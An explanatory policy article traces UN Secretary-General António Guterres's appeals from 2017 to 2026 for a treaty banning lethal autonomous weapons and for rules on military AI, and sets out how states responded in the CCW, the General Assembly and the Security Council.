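# António Guterres's calls to govern military AI and ban lethal autonomous weapons

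## What can a Secretary-General do about military AI, and where do states discuss it?

António Guterres, a former prime minister of Portugal and an engineer by training, became Secretary-General of the United Nations (UN) in January 2017. His term ends on 31 December 2026. Since 2018 he has called for a ban on weapons that kill without human control, and in 2023 he asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. They have not done so. In November 2026 governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting an instrument, but left open whether it would be legally binding. Guterres has also asked for international rules on other military uses of artificial intelligence (AI).

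Much of the gap between what Guterres has asked for and what has happened is due to his office's limited formal power and the voting rules of the bodies where states discuss military AI.

### The powers of the office

The Secretary-General heads the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, and is the organization's "chief administrative officer" under Chapter XV of the UN Charter. The General Assembly appoints him on the recommendation of the Security Council. He attends the meetings of the main UN bodies, carries out other functions they entrust to him, and reports to the Assembly every year. He may also bring to the Security Council any matter that he thinks threatens international peace. Article 100 forbids him to take instructions from any government. He can recommend action to states, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Secretariat of the UN*. He cannot make law or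 open treaty negotiations, which only states can do.

That leaves the Secretary-General with persuasion. One way to persuade states is through the reports they request. The General Assembly asked Guterres for a report on autonomous weapons, which he delivered in 2024. In May 2025 it held two days of consultations in New York, partly so that states could consider the report. Ninety-six states took part, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Guterres's first report on AI in the military domain followed in 2025. A Secretary-General can also convene advisers, as Guterres did with a panel on digital cooperation in July 2018 and a board on AI in 2023.

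He can also publish proposals that nobody asked for, such as his disarmament agenda, *Securing our common future* (United Nations, 2018). The UN library's record describes it as a "non-paper", the diplomats' word for a text with no official standing. Because a Secretary-General is independent of governments, he can take a position that several major powers reject, but they are not obliged to act on it.

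### Autonomous weapons, other military AI and civilian AI

Once activated, a lethal autonomous weapons system selects and engages targets without further human intervention. For example, a drone could search an area after launch and attack any vehicle whose shape and heat match a stored profile, without anyone approving the strike.

States have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, which would determine what a treaty covers. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN expert group on the subject, refers to systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target". India, Japan and Singapore want all three verbs so that the definition excludes guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, among others, say that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that including both verbs could make the definition too narrow.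 China, Israel, Russia and the United States insist on the word "lethal". Most states would drop it, since a weapon that wounds people or destroys buildings raises many of the same problems. Bruun and colleagues attribute these disagreements to states' interests in how broad or narrow any future rules should be.

Military AI is a much wider category than autonomous weapons, and includes software for intelligence, planning and target recommendation. Software that sifts surveillance images and proposes targets to an officer is military AI, but it is not an autonomous weapon so long as the officer makes the decision. The distinction becomes less clear if the officer has a few seconds and approves whatever appears on the screen. A ban on autonomous weapons would not necessarily cover such software.

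Civilian AI can affect security even if no army has bought it. In July 2023, Guterres warned the Security Council about deepfakes and about AI-enabled cyberattacks that were already hitting critical infrastructure and the UN's own peacekeeping and humanitarian operations (Guterres, 2023, *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*). Regulating such tools raises questions about companies and criminals that a weapons treaty would not settle.

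### What the law of war already requires

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to all weapons, including autonomous ones. Most of the legal argument turns on these duties:

- Distinction: attackers must tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and must not direct attacks at civilians.
- Proportionality: attackers must not strike if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate.
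- Precautions: attackers must take feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians, and must call off the attack if it becomes clear that it would be unlawful.

The drone described above could fail on each count. A farmer's truck may match the stored profile. A real ammunition truck may be parked beside a clinic, so someone must weigh the military value of the strike against the risk to the patients inside. Or a school bus may pull up after the drone has been launched.

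In the United Nations' *An Agenda for Disarmament* (2018), Guterres argued that machines were still far from making such judgments reliably, though he accepted that technology might make some weapons more accurate. That argument weakens as the technology improves. He also set out the view that humanitarian law presupposes human judgment and accountability, so no machine could ever comply on its own, however advanced the technology.

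States divide along similar lines. At the expert group's 2019 meetings, Russia and the United States argued that autonomous weapons could improve compliance with the law by applying force more precisely, according to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin's *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. Brazil, Chile and Pakistan thought that the weapons would undermine the law, and Brazil also feared that they would dilute accountability. Precision addresses only part of these concerns, because a weapon can hit its target exactly and still have selected the wrong one.

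Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Many states consider these reviews a useful safeguard. Austria objected in 2019 that each state conducts them at its own discretion, so they do not produce an international standard. The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a group of scientists, said that functions built on machine learning are hard to review.

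### The forums and their voting rules

The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty on mines, incendiary weapons and other arms. It has 128 parties, according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'* (2026). The parties have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and since 2017 through a Group of Governmental Experts, which is also open to observer states and non-governmental organizations.

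The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. In 2018 France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected negotiations on new law, according to *UN seeks to retain human control over force* by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of organizations that campaigns for a ban. The group met three times in 2021 and considered options ranging from a binding treaty to no new legal measures. It could not agree on conclusions or recommendations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

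The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems had a mandate for 2024–26 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group could work on the contents while postponing the dispute over whether they should be binding. Its December 2025 draft kept the condition that no part of the text has consensus until all of it does, so a government can accept a paragraph one year and reopen it the next.

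In the General Assembly, by contrast, each of the 193 UN members has one vote. Under Article 18 of the UN Charter, important questions need a two-thirds majority of members present and voting, and others need a simple majority. Disarmament resolutions go first to a vote in the First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security. A few military powers therefore cannot block a resolution. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted a resolution affirming that autonomous weapons must comply with the law of war, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions.

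A General Assembly resolution on military AI does not bind states, but the Assembly can start treaty negotiations, as it has for conventional and nuclear arms. A treaty binds only the states that join it, however, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017.

The Assembly is also easier for some states to attend, since all have missions in New York but some have none in Geneva. Delegates to the Assembly can discuss police use of autonomous weapons or their spread to armed groups, whereas the CCW talks concentrate on humanitarian law. Even so, most states said at the 2025 consultations that Geneva remained the best forum for the time being.

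The Security Council is the only body that could impose rules on every UN member. A substantive decision needs votes from nine of its 15 members and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Four of those five were among the states that rejected negotiations in 2018. The Council held its first debate on AI in July 2023, but it could not impose a binding ban unless the governments most reluctant to accept one chose not to veto it.

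States can also negotiate a treaty outside the UN framework, as they did with the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention of 1997 and the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008. Willing governments, led by Canada on mines and Norway on cluster munitions, wrote the treaties without waiting for those that objected. China, Russia and the United States joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could be stricter and quicker than anything the CCW is likely to produce, but it would leave out the states with the most advanced programs. Compliance would also be harder to check than with mines, which inspectors can count in a warehouse, because two drones may differ only in the software that determines whether a human must approve a strike.

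### Guterres's statements from 2017 to 2022

Guterres spoke about AI before he called for a ban on autonomous weapons. Guterres (2017), in *Secretary-General's Address to the General Assembly*, listed "the dark side of innovation" among seven threats and devoted a few lines to AI, without mentioning autonomous weapons. He thought traditional forms of regulation no longer worked and offered the UN as a place for governments, companies and scholars to talk.

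At the opening of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, a meeting limited to civilian AI, Guterres quoted himself as having warned in his 2017 speech of an impact on "global security" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He had delivered that passage in French, and the published French text has "la société mondiale" ("world society") instead. Both versions of the remark are about AI in general.

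Guterres first addressed lethal autonomous weapons in detail in his disarmament agenda of May 2018. He promised to support states in drawing up new measures, "political or legally binding", to keep humans in control of the use of force at all times. He urged restraint in developing weapons of doubtful legality and asked for broader study of AI in other military systems. He reported that a growing number of states wanted a preventive prohibition while others thought existing law was sufficient, but he sided with neither group.

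Guterres went a little further than the agenda in his launch speech, *Secretary-General's remarks at the University of Geneva*. He spoke of "legally binding arrangements" and left out the political alternative. He also said, in French, that new weapons using AI and autonomous systems were appearing in violation of existing laws, whereas the agenda expressed only "very real doubts" about whether autonomous weapons could be used lawfully.

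That August the expert group agreed on ten "possible guiding principles", set out in the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). Under these principles, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans must remain responsible for decisions about using weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". States should also consider the risk that terrorists will acquire the weapons, and should not let regulation hamper peaceful technology. Guterres welcomed the principles in September in his *Address to the General Assembly* (2018). He called the prospect of machines with the power to take human life "morally repugnant", but still did not ask for a prohibition.

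On 5 November 2018, at the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, Guterres said that machines with the power and discretion to take human life "should be banned by international law" (*Machines with Power, Discretion to Take Human Life Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant*). He repeated the point to Reuters the same day (Bugge, 2018). *UN head calls for a ban*, by Stop Killer Robots, dates his first call for a ban to this speech and says that the campaign had been pressing him for one since he took office. In the same speech, he said that treaties were too slow for most digital technology and recommended codes of conduct and other looser arrangements instead, so autonomous weapons were an exception to his general view of how to govern AI.

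In March 2019 he took the demand to the expert group. In the United Nations' *Secretary-General's message to Meeting of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), he told delegates that machines able to kill without human involvement "should be prohibited by international law", and said he knew of no state or armed force that favored such weapons. He left the form of any agreement to the delegates, noting that some wanted new law and others political measures. He backed the CCW as a suitable place to settle the question.

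In 2019, the group dropped the word "possible" from the principles and added an eleventh, on human–machine interaction. CCW states adopted the full list that November. The new principle ties this interaction to compliance with the law and lets its "quality and extent" depend on context. The International Committee of the Red Cross welcomed the addition the same month (ICRC, 2019). But the United States, which preferred "human judgement", insisted on removing "human control" as a stand-alone term from the group's 2019 report, as Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin describe. Earlier reports had used the term, and Brazil and other delegations criticized the deletion.

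The principles do not prohibit any weapon, and states adopted them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". France and Germany nevertheless presented them elsewhere as a political declaration, a move that the British disarmament organization Article 36 (2019) criticized in a policy note. Guterres still called them "an important line in the sand" in 2019, and in 2023 he cited them to the Security Council as a starting point for governing AI.

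Meanwhile, Guterres continued to call for a ban. In September 2021, he told the General Assembly that weapons able to pick their own targets "should be banned" (The Washington Times, 2021). In July 2023, he added a deadline and an outline of what a treaty should prohibit, both of which were missing from his 2018 and 2019 statements.

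## What exactly has Guterres asked states to ban, and why?

In *A New Agenda for Peace*, a policy brief the United Nations published in July 2023, Guterres recommended that states conclude a legally binding treaty by 2026. The treaty would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that work "without human control or oversight, and which cannot be used in compliance with" humanitarian law, and it would regulate all other autonomous weapons. After agreeing on the text, states would still have to ratify it, so even a treaty concluded on time might not bind anyone for several years.

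Guterres had previewed the recommendation to the Security Council on 18 July. In that speech he gave the same deadline and described the banned weapons in the same way, but he did not mention regulating other autonomous weapons. He also agreed with experts who wanted to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons "without human control", and in doing so he added no condition about humanitarian law.

The Secretariat consulted governments before Guterres published the brief. Thirty-three states sent written submissions, and 11 of them, including China, France and Russia, raised autonomous weapons or military uses of new technology, according to Stop Killer Robots' *UN Secretary-General calls for new international law*.

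### Two ways to read the ban

The treaty's scope depends heavily on the word "and". If a weapon must both lack human control and be impossible to use in compliance with humanitarian law, the ban covers only weapons that no one could use lawfully. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), Guterres's United Nations report to the General Assembly, records several states' view that such weapons are already illegal. A treaty on those terms would mainly put an existing prohibition in writing. That could still be useful, because governments often disagree about whether a particular weapon is unlawful.

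The second half of the phrase could also mean that weapons without human control should be banned because they cannot comply with the law. The treaty would then cover every lethal weapon that works without human control, a much larger group.

Guterres's other statements support this broader reading. In the brief, just before the recommendation, he called for a ban on machines that take lives without human involvement, whether or not they could comply with the law. In the 2024 report he wrote that human control is widely recognized as essential for compliance. But the grammar of that report supports the narrower reading, because he removed the comma and changed "and which" to "and that", so the two halves look more like joint conditions. Many states used clearer wording, which the report records but Guterres did not adopt. They wanted to ban systems completely outside human control "and those"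 that could not comply with humanitarian law, so either defect would be enough for a ban.

The phrase "control or oversight" leaves another gap. A weapon that picks its own targets while an operator watches and can stop it is under human oversight, even if the operator has only a few seconds to react. It would fall outside the ban on either reading, and states would have to regulate it instead. Several states told Guterres that nominal human input was not enough.

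Alongside the recommendation, he has continued to use his 2018 slogan that international law should ban machines with the "power and discretion" to take lives without human involvement. The slogan leaves out oversight and compliance with the law.

### Three weapons as test cases

| Weapon | If it must lack control and be unable to comply | If lack of control is enough | Under the slogan |
|---|---|---|---|
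| Ship's automatic missile defense | Allowed | Allowed while the crew supervises it | Allowed |
| Munition that hunts radars | Allowed | Depends on whether limits set before launch count as control | Unclear |
| Drone that picks out people | Banned only if it has no lawful use | Banned unless someone supervises it | Banned |

A warship's missile defense tracks incoming missiles and fires at them automatically, because the crew may have only seconds to react. The crew switches it on, watches it and can switch it off. It is usually fired over open sea, so the risk to civilians is low. The treaty Guterres proposes would regulate this system rather than ban it. Several states would not count certain air and missile defenses as lethal autonomous weapons. They told him that these systems are defensive, follow predictable rules and have been used for decades without legal controversy.

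A radar-hunting munition circles over an area until it detects a signal from an enemy radar, then dives into it. Nobody chooses the particular radar, and the operator may be unable to call the munition back. An air-defense radar is a lawful target, and an army could use the munition lawfully over desert with no civilians nearby. It is harder to say whether the munition lacks human control. The operator chose the area, the time limit and the type of target, and states listed all three choices among the elements of human control in the 2024 report, along with the ability to interrupt or deactivate the weapon, which this operator may lack. The munition aims at a radar but may kill the crew beside it, so the slogan does not settle the matter.

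The drone searches for anyone who looks like an enemy fighter and attacks without human approval. The law protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. If the drone cannot recognize them, its manufacturer would be wrong to argue that an army may use it lawfully even on a front line that all civilians have left.

Guterres condemns this third kind of weapon most strongly. In 2024 he called the "autonomous targeting of humans by machines" a moral line that states must not cross. Several states want an explicit ban on weapons designed to target people, but his recommendation does not include one. The treaty he proposes might therefore allow the drone if someone supervised it or it had some lawful use.

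The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) draws the line differently. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) says the aim is "not to ban all autonomous weapons". The ICRC supports a two-tier approach that would prohibit some autonomous weapons, including unpredictable ones and those that target people directly, and restrict the rest. This would ban the drone even with a supervisor, but allow the other two weapons as long as they were predictable. States were still debating where to draw this line when SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, published its 2026 yearbook.

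### The arguments for a ban and the objections

Guterres argues on moral grounds that a machine should not decide to kill a person. Some states explained in their replies to him that machines lack empathy, compassion and moral reasoning, and that killing people by an automated process denies their dignity.

The main objection to a ban is that machines might make fewer mistakes than soldiers. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a family's car, whereas a machine does not get frightened or tired. Russia and the United States cited greater precision in 2019, and the 2024 report lists another possible benefit, avoiding errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state. If autonomous weapons did protect civilians better, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths.

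The ICRC replies that promoters of new weapons often make this claim, but that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". This is weak evidence about autonomous weapons, since commanders can also devastate a city with accurate weapons under full human control. A better reply is that armies could often use the same sensors and software to advise a person who still makes the decision. Other opponents would object to the weapons however accurate they became. Global Issues reports that Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, says machines do not understand the value of human life.

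Guterres's legal argument is that autonomous weapons "may strain or even erode existing legal frameworks". Several states consider existing humanitarian law sufficient because it already prohibits attacks on civilians, whatever technology an army uses. Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric replied in their October 2023 *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President* that, without a specific agreement, states can hold different views about how the general rules apply. For example, one government may think that limits set before launch are enough for the radar-hunting munition, while another may insist that the operator be able to call it back.

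The objection is strongest against a treaty that bans only weapons that are already unlawful. It is weaker against the other half of Guterres's proposal, because existing law does not specify how long an autonomous weapon may search for targets or over how large an area.

Autonomous weapons could also make it harder to hold anyone accountable for an unlawful attack. Suppose the drone kills a group of farmers. The commander did not choose them as targets, the programmer knew nothing about the mission, and the manufacturer sold a product that had passed its tests. In November 2026 Guterres told the Security Council that AI must not become "a convenient alibi to bypass accountability", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

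One answer is that the law already assigns responsibility. Several states stressed in the 2024 report that commanders are accountable for all force used under their command, "whether exercised by a human subordinate or a machine", and that states are responsible for the unlawful use of a weapon. But a prosecutor usually has to prove intent or knowledge to convict a commander of a war crime. That is difficult to prove if nobody could have predicted what the weapon would do. This difficulty supports a ban on unpredictable weapons more than a ban on all weapons without human control.

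Guterres also fears that the weapons will spread. In the New Agenda for Peace, he wrote that terrorists and other armed groups could easily obtain new military technologies, and called this a major threat. He and Spoljaric added in 2023 that autonomous weapons might make leaders more willing to go to war, because the weapons would seem to reduce the risk to soldiers and civilians. Several states also worried that conflicts could escalate if opposing systems reacted to each other faster than commanders could intervene.

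A treaty might do little about this if major military powers stayed out, and armed groups would not be parties to it. Countries that have acquired the technology are reluctant to accept restrictions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons*. The ICRC points to a CCW protocol that banned blinding laser weapons before they were widely used. But armies could give up blinding lasers without losing much. Autonomy is useful for many more tasks, such as keeping a drone working after the enemy jams its radio link. A treaty without the major powers could still stop its members from making or exporting the weapons, but it would not prevent an arms race among the states outside it.

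The lack of an agreed definition also makes it hard to say in advance what a treaty would cover. Several states told Guterres that they did not need an exact definition to begin negotiations, and some thought they could agree on one while drafting specific prohibitions. That approach is reasonable for borderline cases such as missile defenses, which negotiators could exempt. It is less convincing for human control, on which his whole proposal depends. The 2024 report records the view that no single standard of control would be appropriate.

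### How his wording changed

Guterres asked for a legally binding instrument every time, but by August 2026 he was asking states to start negotiations rather than finish them.

| Date | Request | Weapons to prohibit | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Conclude an instrument | Lethal systems without human control or oversight that cannot comply with humanitarian law | 2026 |
| October 2023 | Launch and conclude negotiations | Systems with unpredictable effects; machines that kill without human involvement | 2026 |
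| May 2025 | Conclude an instrument | Machines that kill without human control | 2026 |
| August 2026 | Begin negotiations now | Not specified | None for concluding |
| 16 November 2026 | "Move towards negotiating" | Not specified | None |

In their joint appeal of October 2023, Guterres and Spoljaric dropped the word "lethal" and the condition about humanitarian law. They asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects cannot be predicted, such as those controlled by machine learning, which they called "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself". That is an exaggeration, because developers usually train such software before an army uses it, and it then stays fixed, although it can still react unexpectedly to unfamiliar situations. A ban that took this example literally would cover a ship's missile defense that relied on machine learning but not an older one that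 did the same job.

They proposed limiting where, when and for how long armies use all other autonomous weapons, what the weapons strike and how much force they apply. Operators would also have to be able to supervise the weapons, intervene in time and switch them off. The New Agenda for Peace had not said what the regulations should contain.

In May 2025, Guterres called for a ban on machines that take lives "without human control" (*Secretary-General's video message to the informal consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2025). In 2023 he had said "without human involvement". The new wording could cover more weapons, because a person who launches a drone is involved in the attack but may have no control over whom it kills. In the 2025 message, Guterres repeated the 2026 deadline but did not mention regulating other autonomous weapons.

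In August 2026, the ICRC published another appeal from Guterres and Spoljaric. They said that negotiations "must begin now" and that the CCW's review conference in November offered the clearest path. They asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" but did not say which weapons to prohibit. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* reports that they wanted to prohibit unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people. The ICRC had proposed those prohibitions in June, but the joint appeal does not include them. PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* notes that the appeal does not call for a blanket ban.

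In his video message to the review conference on 16 November, Guterres used weaker wording than in August, when he had wanted negotiations to begin at once. He now asked governments to "move towards negotiating", which they could do by agreeing to more preparatory talks. He also called the elements drafted by the expert group a strong basis to build on, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *BM'den, "otonom silah sistemlerinin kullanımı ve yayılmasını önlemek için harekete geçme" çağrısı*.

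Eight days later, after the conference had ended, he returned to the stronger wording. He told the Security Council that states should urgently launch negotiations (Xinhua) and that "killer robots must have no place in our future" (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026). Deeb (2026) writes in *U.N. urges responsible AI use and safeguards against autonomous weapons* that the instrument Guterres wanted would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

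### His other requests on military AI

In the New Agenda for Peace, Guterres also addressed AI outside autonomous weapons, asking each state to develop a national strategy for responsible AI, consistent with humanitarian and human rights law. He wanted states to develop "norms, rules and principles" for military AI through a multilateral process that would also involve companies, academics and civil society. He also asked them to agree on a global framework to regulate the use of AI and other data-driven technology in counter-terrorism and strengthen oversight of it.

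In his July 2023 speech to the Security Council, Guterres also asked states to agree that human control over nuclear weapons is essential and "should never be withdrawn". In November 2026, he called the possible integration of AI into nuclear command systems "a recipe for catastrophe".

He did not set a deadline for any of these requests in 2023, and he did not ask for a treaty on military AI as a whole. Norms and principles can be voluntary, so software that recommends targets could end up under looser rules than autonomous weapons.

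## How far did he want UN-wide AI governance to cover military uses?

Guterres wanted the UN to deal with military AI, but mostly through a process separate from its work on civilian AI. In 2023 he did not clearly separate the two. States did so in 2025, when they created an expert panel and an annual meeting on AI and limited both to non-military matters. By then he had asked for a dedicated forum on military AI, and states responded with three days of informal talks.

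### The UN body he welcomed in 2023

At the Security Council's first debate on AI, in July 2023, Guterres welcomed calls from some governments for a new UN entity to help govern the technology. The entity would help countries reduce risks, and would set up and run agreed "mechanisms of monitoring and governance". He named the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as models.

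Guterres did not say whether the new body would cover military AI. He warned in the same speech that both military and non-military uses could have very serious consequences for peace, which suggests a broad remit. But he also said he would ask states for a multilateral process on military applications, and he did not link that process to the new body.

His three models also suggest a mainly civilian body. The aviation organization deals with civil flying, and the climate panel assesses research. The IAEA comes closest to military matters because its inspectors check that states don't divert nuclear material from civilian programs to weapons. An AI equivalent might check whether armies were using models that companies had built for civilians. Guterres himself pointed out the main difficulty, which is that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world "leaving very little trace".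 Inspectors can weigh uranium to find out whether any is missing, but they can't detect a copied AI model that way because the original stays in place.

None of the UN Security Council's 15 members specifically backed a new UN body, according to the record of its *9381st meeting* (2023). Russia opposed "supranational oversight bodies for AI". It also questioned whether the Council should discuss AI, since other forums already covered autonomous weapons and digital security. China came closest to Guterres's position. It wanted the UN to play the central coordinating role and offered to promote an international mechanism open to every country.

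The United States did not comment on the proposed body and instead asked governments to endorse its own political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Ecuador wanted a legally binding framework. Mozambique said that states should negotiate a treaty if credible evidence emerged that AI threatened human existence.

Brazil worried that the Council might treat AI too much as a security problem. It said that developers had created AI mostly for civilian use and that peaceful uses would probably affect societies most. Brazil preferred to hold the long-term discussion in the General Assembly, and Ghana also wanted the wider membership involved.

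As a first step, Guterres set up a High-Level Advisory Body on AI to report on options for global governance. Its final report, in September 2024, recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue but did not recommend an agency for the time being.

### How states limited the new institutions to civilian AI

That same month the General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on international cooperation, with an annex on digital technology called the Global Digital Compact. In the Compact, states decided to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Compact applies only to the "non-military domain". The main text of the Pact mentions military AI but asks states only to keep assessing its risks and opportunities.

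Costa Rica and Spain then led talks on how the Panel and the Dialogue would work. Each draft from June to July excluded military AI more firmly than the last. The Assembly adopted the final text as resolution 79/325, without a vote, in August 2025.

| Text | What it limits to non-military AI |
|---|---|
| Earlier June 2025 draft | The Global Digital Compact |
| 24 June 2025 draft | The resolution |
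| 17 July 2025 draft | The resolution and the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue |
| Adopted text, 26 August 2025 | Same as the July draft |

The first of these drafts, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the Compact. Under this draft, the Panel would assess research on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI, without excluding any use, so it could have argued that AI on the battlefield was part of its job.

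The United Nations draft of 24 June stated that the resolution "focuses on" non-military AI. This wording could have let the Panel and the Dialogue address military uses, because it described only the resolution and not their activities. The draft of 17 July ruled that out by adding that their activities "are limited to the non-military domain". None of the drafts shows which governments asked for the change.

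The adopted text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), kept the July wording but weakened what the Dialogue could produce. Under the July draft, governments would have negotiated a declaration on priorities for international AI governance, while the final resolution asks only for consultations on "common understandings". The Panel is similar to the climate panel because its 40 experts write reports that must be "non-prescriptive". Unlike the IAEA, neither institution can carry out inspections.

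Even the UN can blur the line between military and non-military AI governance. UNRIC, its regional information center for Western Europe, covered the September 2025 debates on AI in war in *A debate moves from fiction to reality*. The article lists the Panel and the Dialogue among the UN's responses, although states had excluded military AI from both a month before those debates.

### A separate process for military AI

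The General Assembly first took up military AI in 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. Until then, groups of states had discussed it outside the UN. The Netherlands and South Korea, which had started one series of summits on the subject, sponsored resolution 79/239, and the Assembly adopted it that December. The resolution affirms that international law applies to military AI at every stage, from design to use. It also asked Guterres to report on military uses other than autonomous weapons.

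Thirty-one states sent him their views, compared with 73 for his 2024 report on autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues suggest that states have more developed positions on autonomous weapons, or more capacity to address them. China and Russia replied by the April 2025 deadline, but the United States did not.

Most of the resulting report, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), summarizes these replies. Some states preferred a legally binding framework, while others saw no need for new law. Several opposed the idea of norms for "responsible" use because states had not reached consensus on it. Several wanted a dedicated process, such as a working group open to all UN members, but the report also records the view that it was too early for one. Some thought the CCW expert group was the best forum. Others objected that its mandate was too specific and that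 many countries did not belong to the convention.

Guterres gave his own views in the last 12 paragraphs of the report, which he published in June 2025. He noted that states had discussed military AI largely outside the UN, and he recommended "concrete steps" toward "a dedicated and inclusive process" that would cover the whole subject. He did not suggest giving this work to the Dialogue, whose terms states were still negotiating at the time.

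He also warned that armies can easily repurpose civilian AI and that this makes oversight and accountability harder. He urged states to examine this "blurring of lines" carefully. A forum on military AI would therefore have to consider civilian products too.

On 24 September 2025, Guterres told the Security Council that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm". UNRIC lists four priorities from the speech: human control over the use of force, coherent global rules, protection against deepfakes and disinformation, and help for countries that lack AI skills and computing power. The next day he helped launch the Dialogue, which could address only the civilian concerns on that list.

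The United States rejected the broader project. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that his government opposed all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. That objection applied to both civilian and military AI.

In December 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 80/58, again sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The resolution set up three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, open to companies, academics and civil society as well as governments. The Dutch delegation said in its statement to the First Committee, *UNGA 1C80*, that the resolution built on Guterres's report.

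Bruun and colleagues describe the exchanges as a possible step toward the process Guterres had requested. The step was small, since the exchanges only had to produce a factual summary. Small Wars Journal (2026) noted that the talks, though called "informal", were the most formal UN process on military AI so far.

The Secretariat had a supporting role. Its disarmament office, UNODA, organized the meeting and was responsible for the summary to the First Committee. UNODA's agenda for it, *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), began with an overview of Guterres's report. Guterres recommended a dedicated process, but states chose to hold informal talks instead.

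The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026, and the United States did not attend. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. Russia firmly opposed anything binding. According to NDTV, India said that humans must remain accountable for the use of force, but it also wanted developing countries to have fair access to AI. Participants did not agree on any measure, though most thought more talks would be useful.

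Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, think the exchanges could lead to a single permanent forum on military AI, but they expect this to be difficult because the great powers are reluctant to develop rules together. They add that some states do not want multilateral talks to specify what international law permits.

### The July 2026 speech and the Maven test

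Three weeks after the exchanges, Guterres opened the first full meeting of the Dialogue, also in Geneva. "The Global Dialogue is about civilian AI," he said. "But AI does not respect that line." He told delegates that the same models and chips had moved onto the battlefield, then repeated his call for a ban on autonomous weapons.

He did not ask the Dialogue to take up either subject. He said that states were "already at the discussion table" on autonomous weapons. His priorities for the Dialogue were safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. He wanted humans to make every high-stakes decision, and gave justice, health care and policing as examples, but not war. He criticized the separation of civilian and military AI but largely kept to it.

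The Maven Smart System is one test of his claim. According to Klare, US forces used this software to help identify targets in Iran between February and April 2026. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Maven ran Claude, a general-purpose AI model made by the US company Anthropic (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in a strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

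If the report is right, it supports what Guterres said about models, since people also use Claude for ordinary office work and programming. The report does not show how much Claude influenced the choice of targets. Claude might have ranked possible targets or only summarized documents, and these uses carry very different risks.

Maven is also a poor example of the weapons he went on to condemn, because it only recommends targets and so would not be covered by the ban he wanted. The Dialogue cannot consider it either, because Maven's use is military. Of the UN processes described here, only the informal exchanges clearly covered such software, and the government using it did not take part.

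### One process or several?

The best argument for a single process is that civilian and military users can depend on the same model and be affected by the same faults. If a model often mistakes ambulances for trucks in aerial photographs, a relief agency planning a convoy and an officer choosing targets both need to know, so shared tests would help both. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who briefed the Security Council in 2023, said that governments could not hold developers accountable without reliable ways to test their systems.

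Some threats can come from either civilian or military actors. If criminals use a commercial model to break into a hospital's computers, the Dialogue can discuss it. If a military cyber unit does the same thing with the same model, the attack becomes a military matter, although the hospital needs the same defenses. A single process would also spare small countries from sending experts to several sets of meetings. In their replies to Guterres, states warned against duplication and fragmentation.

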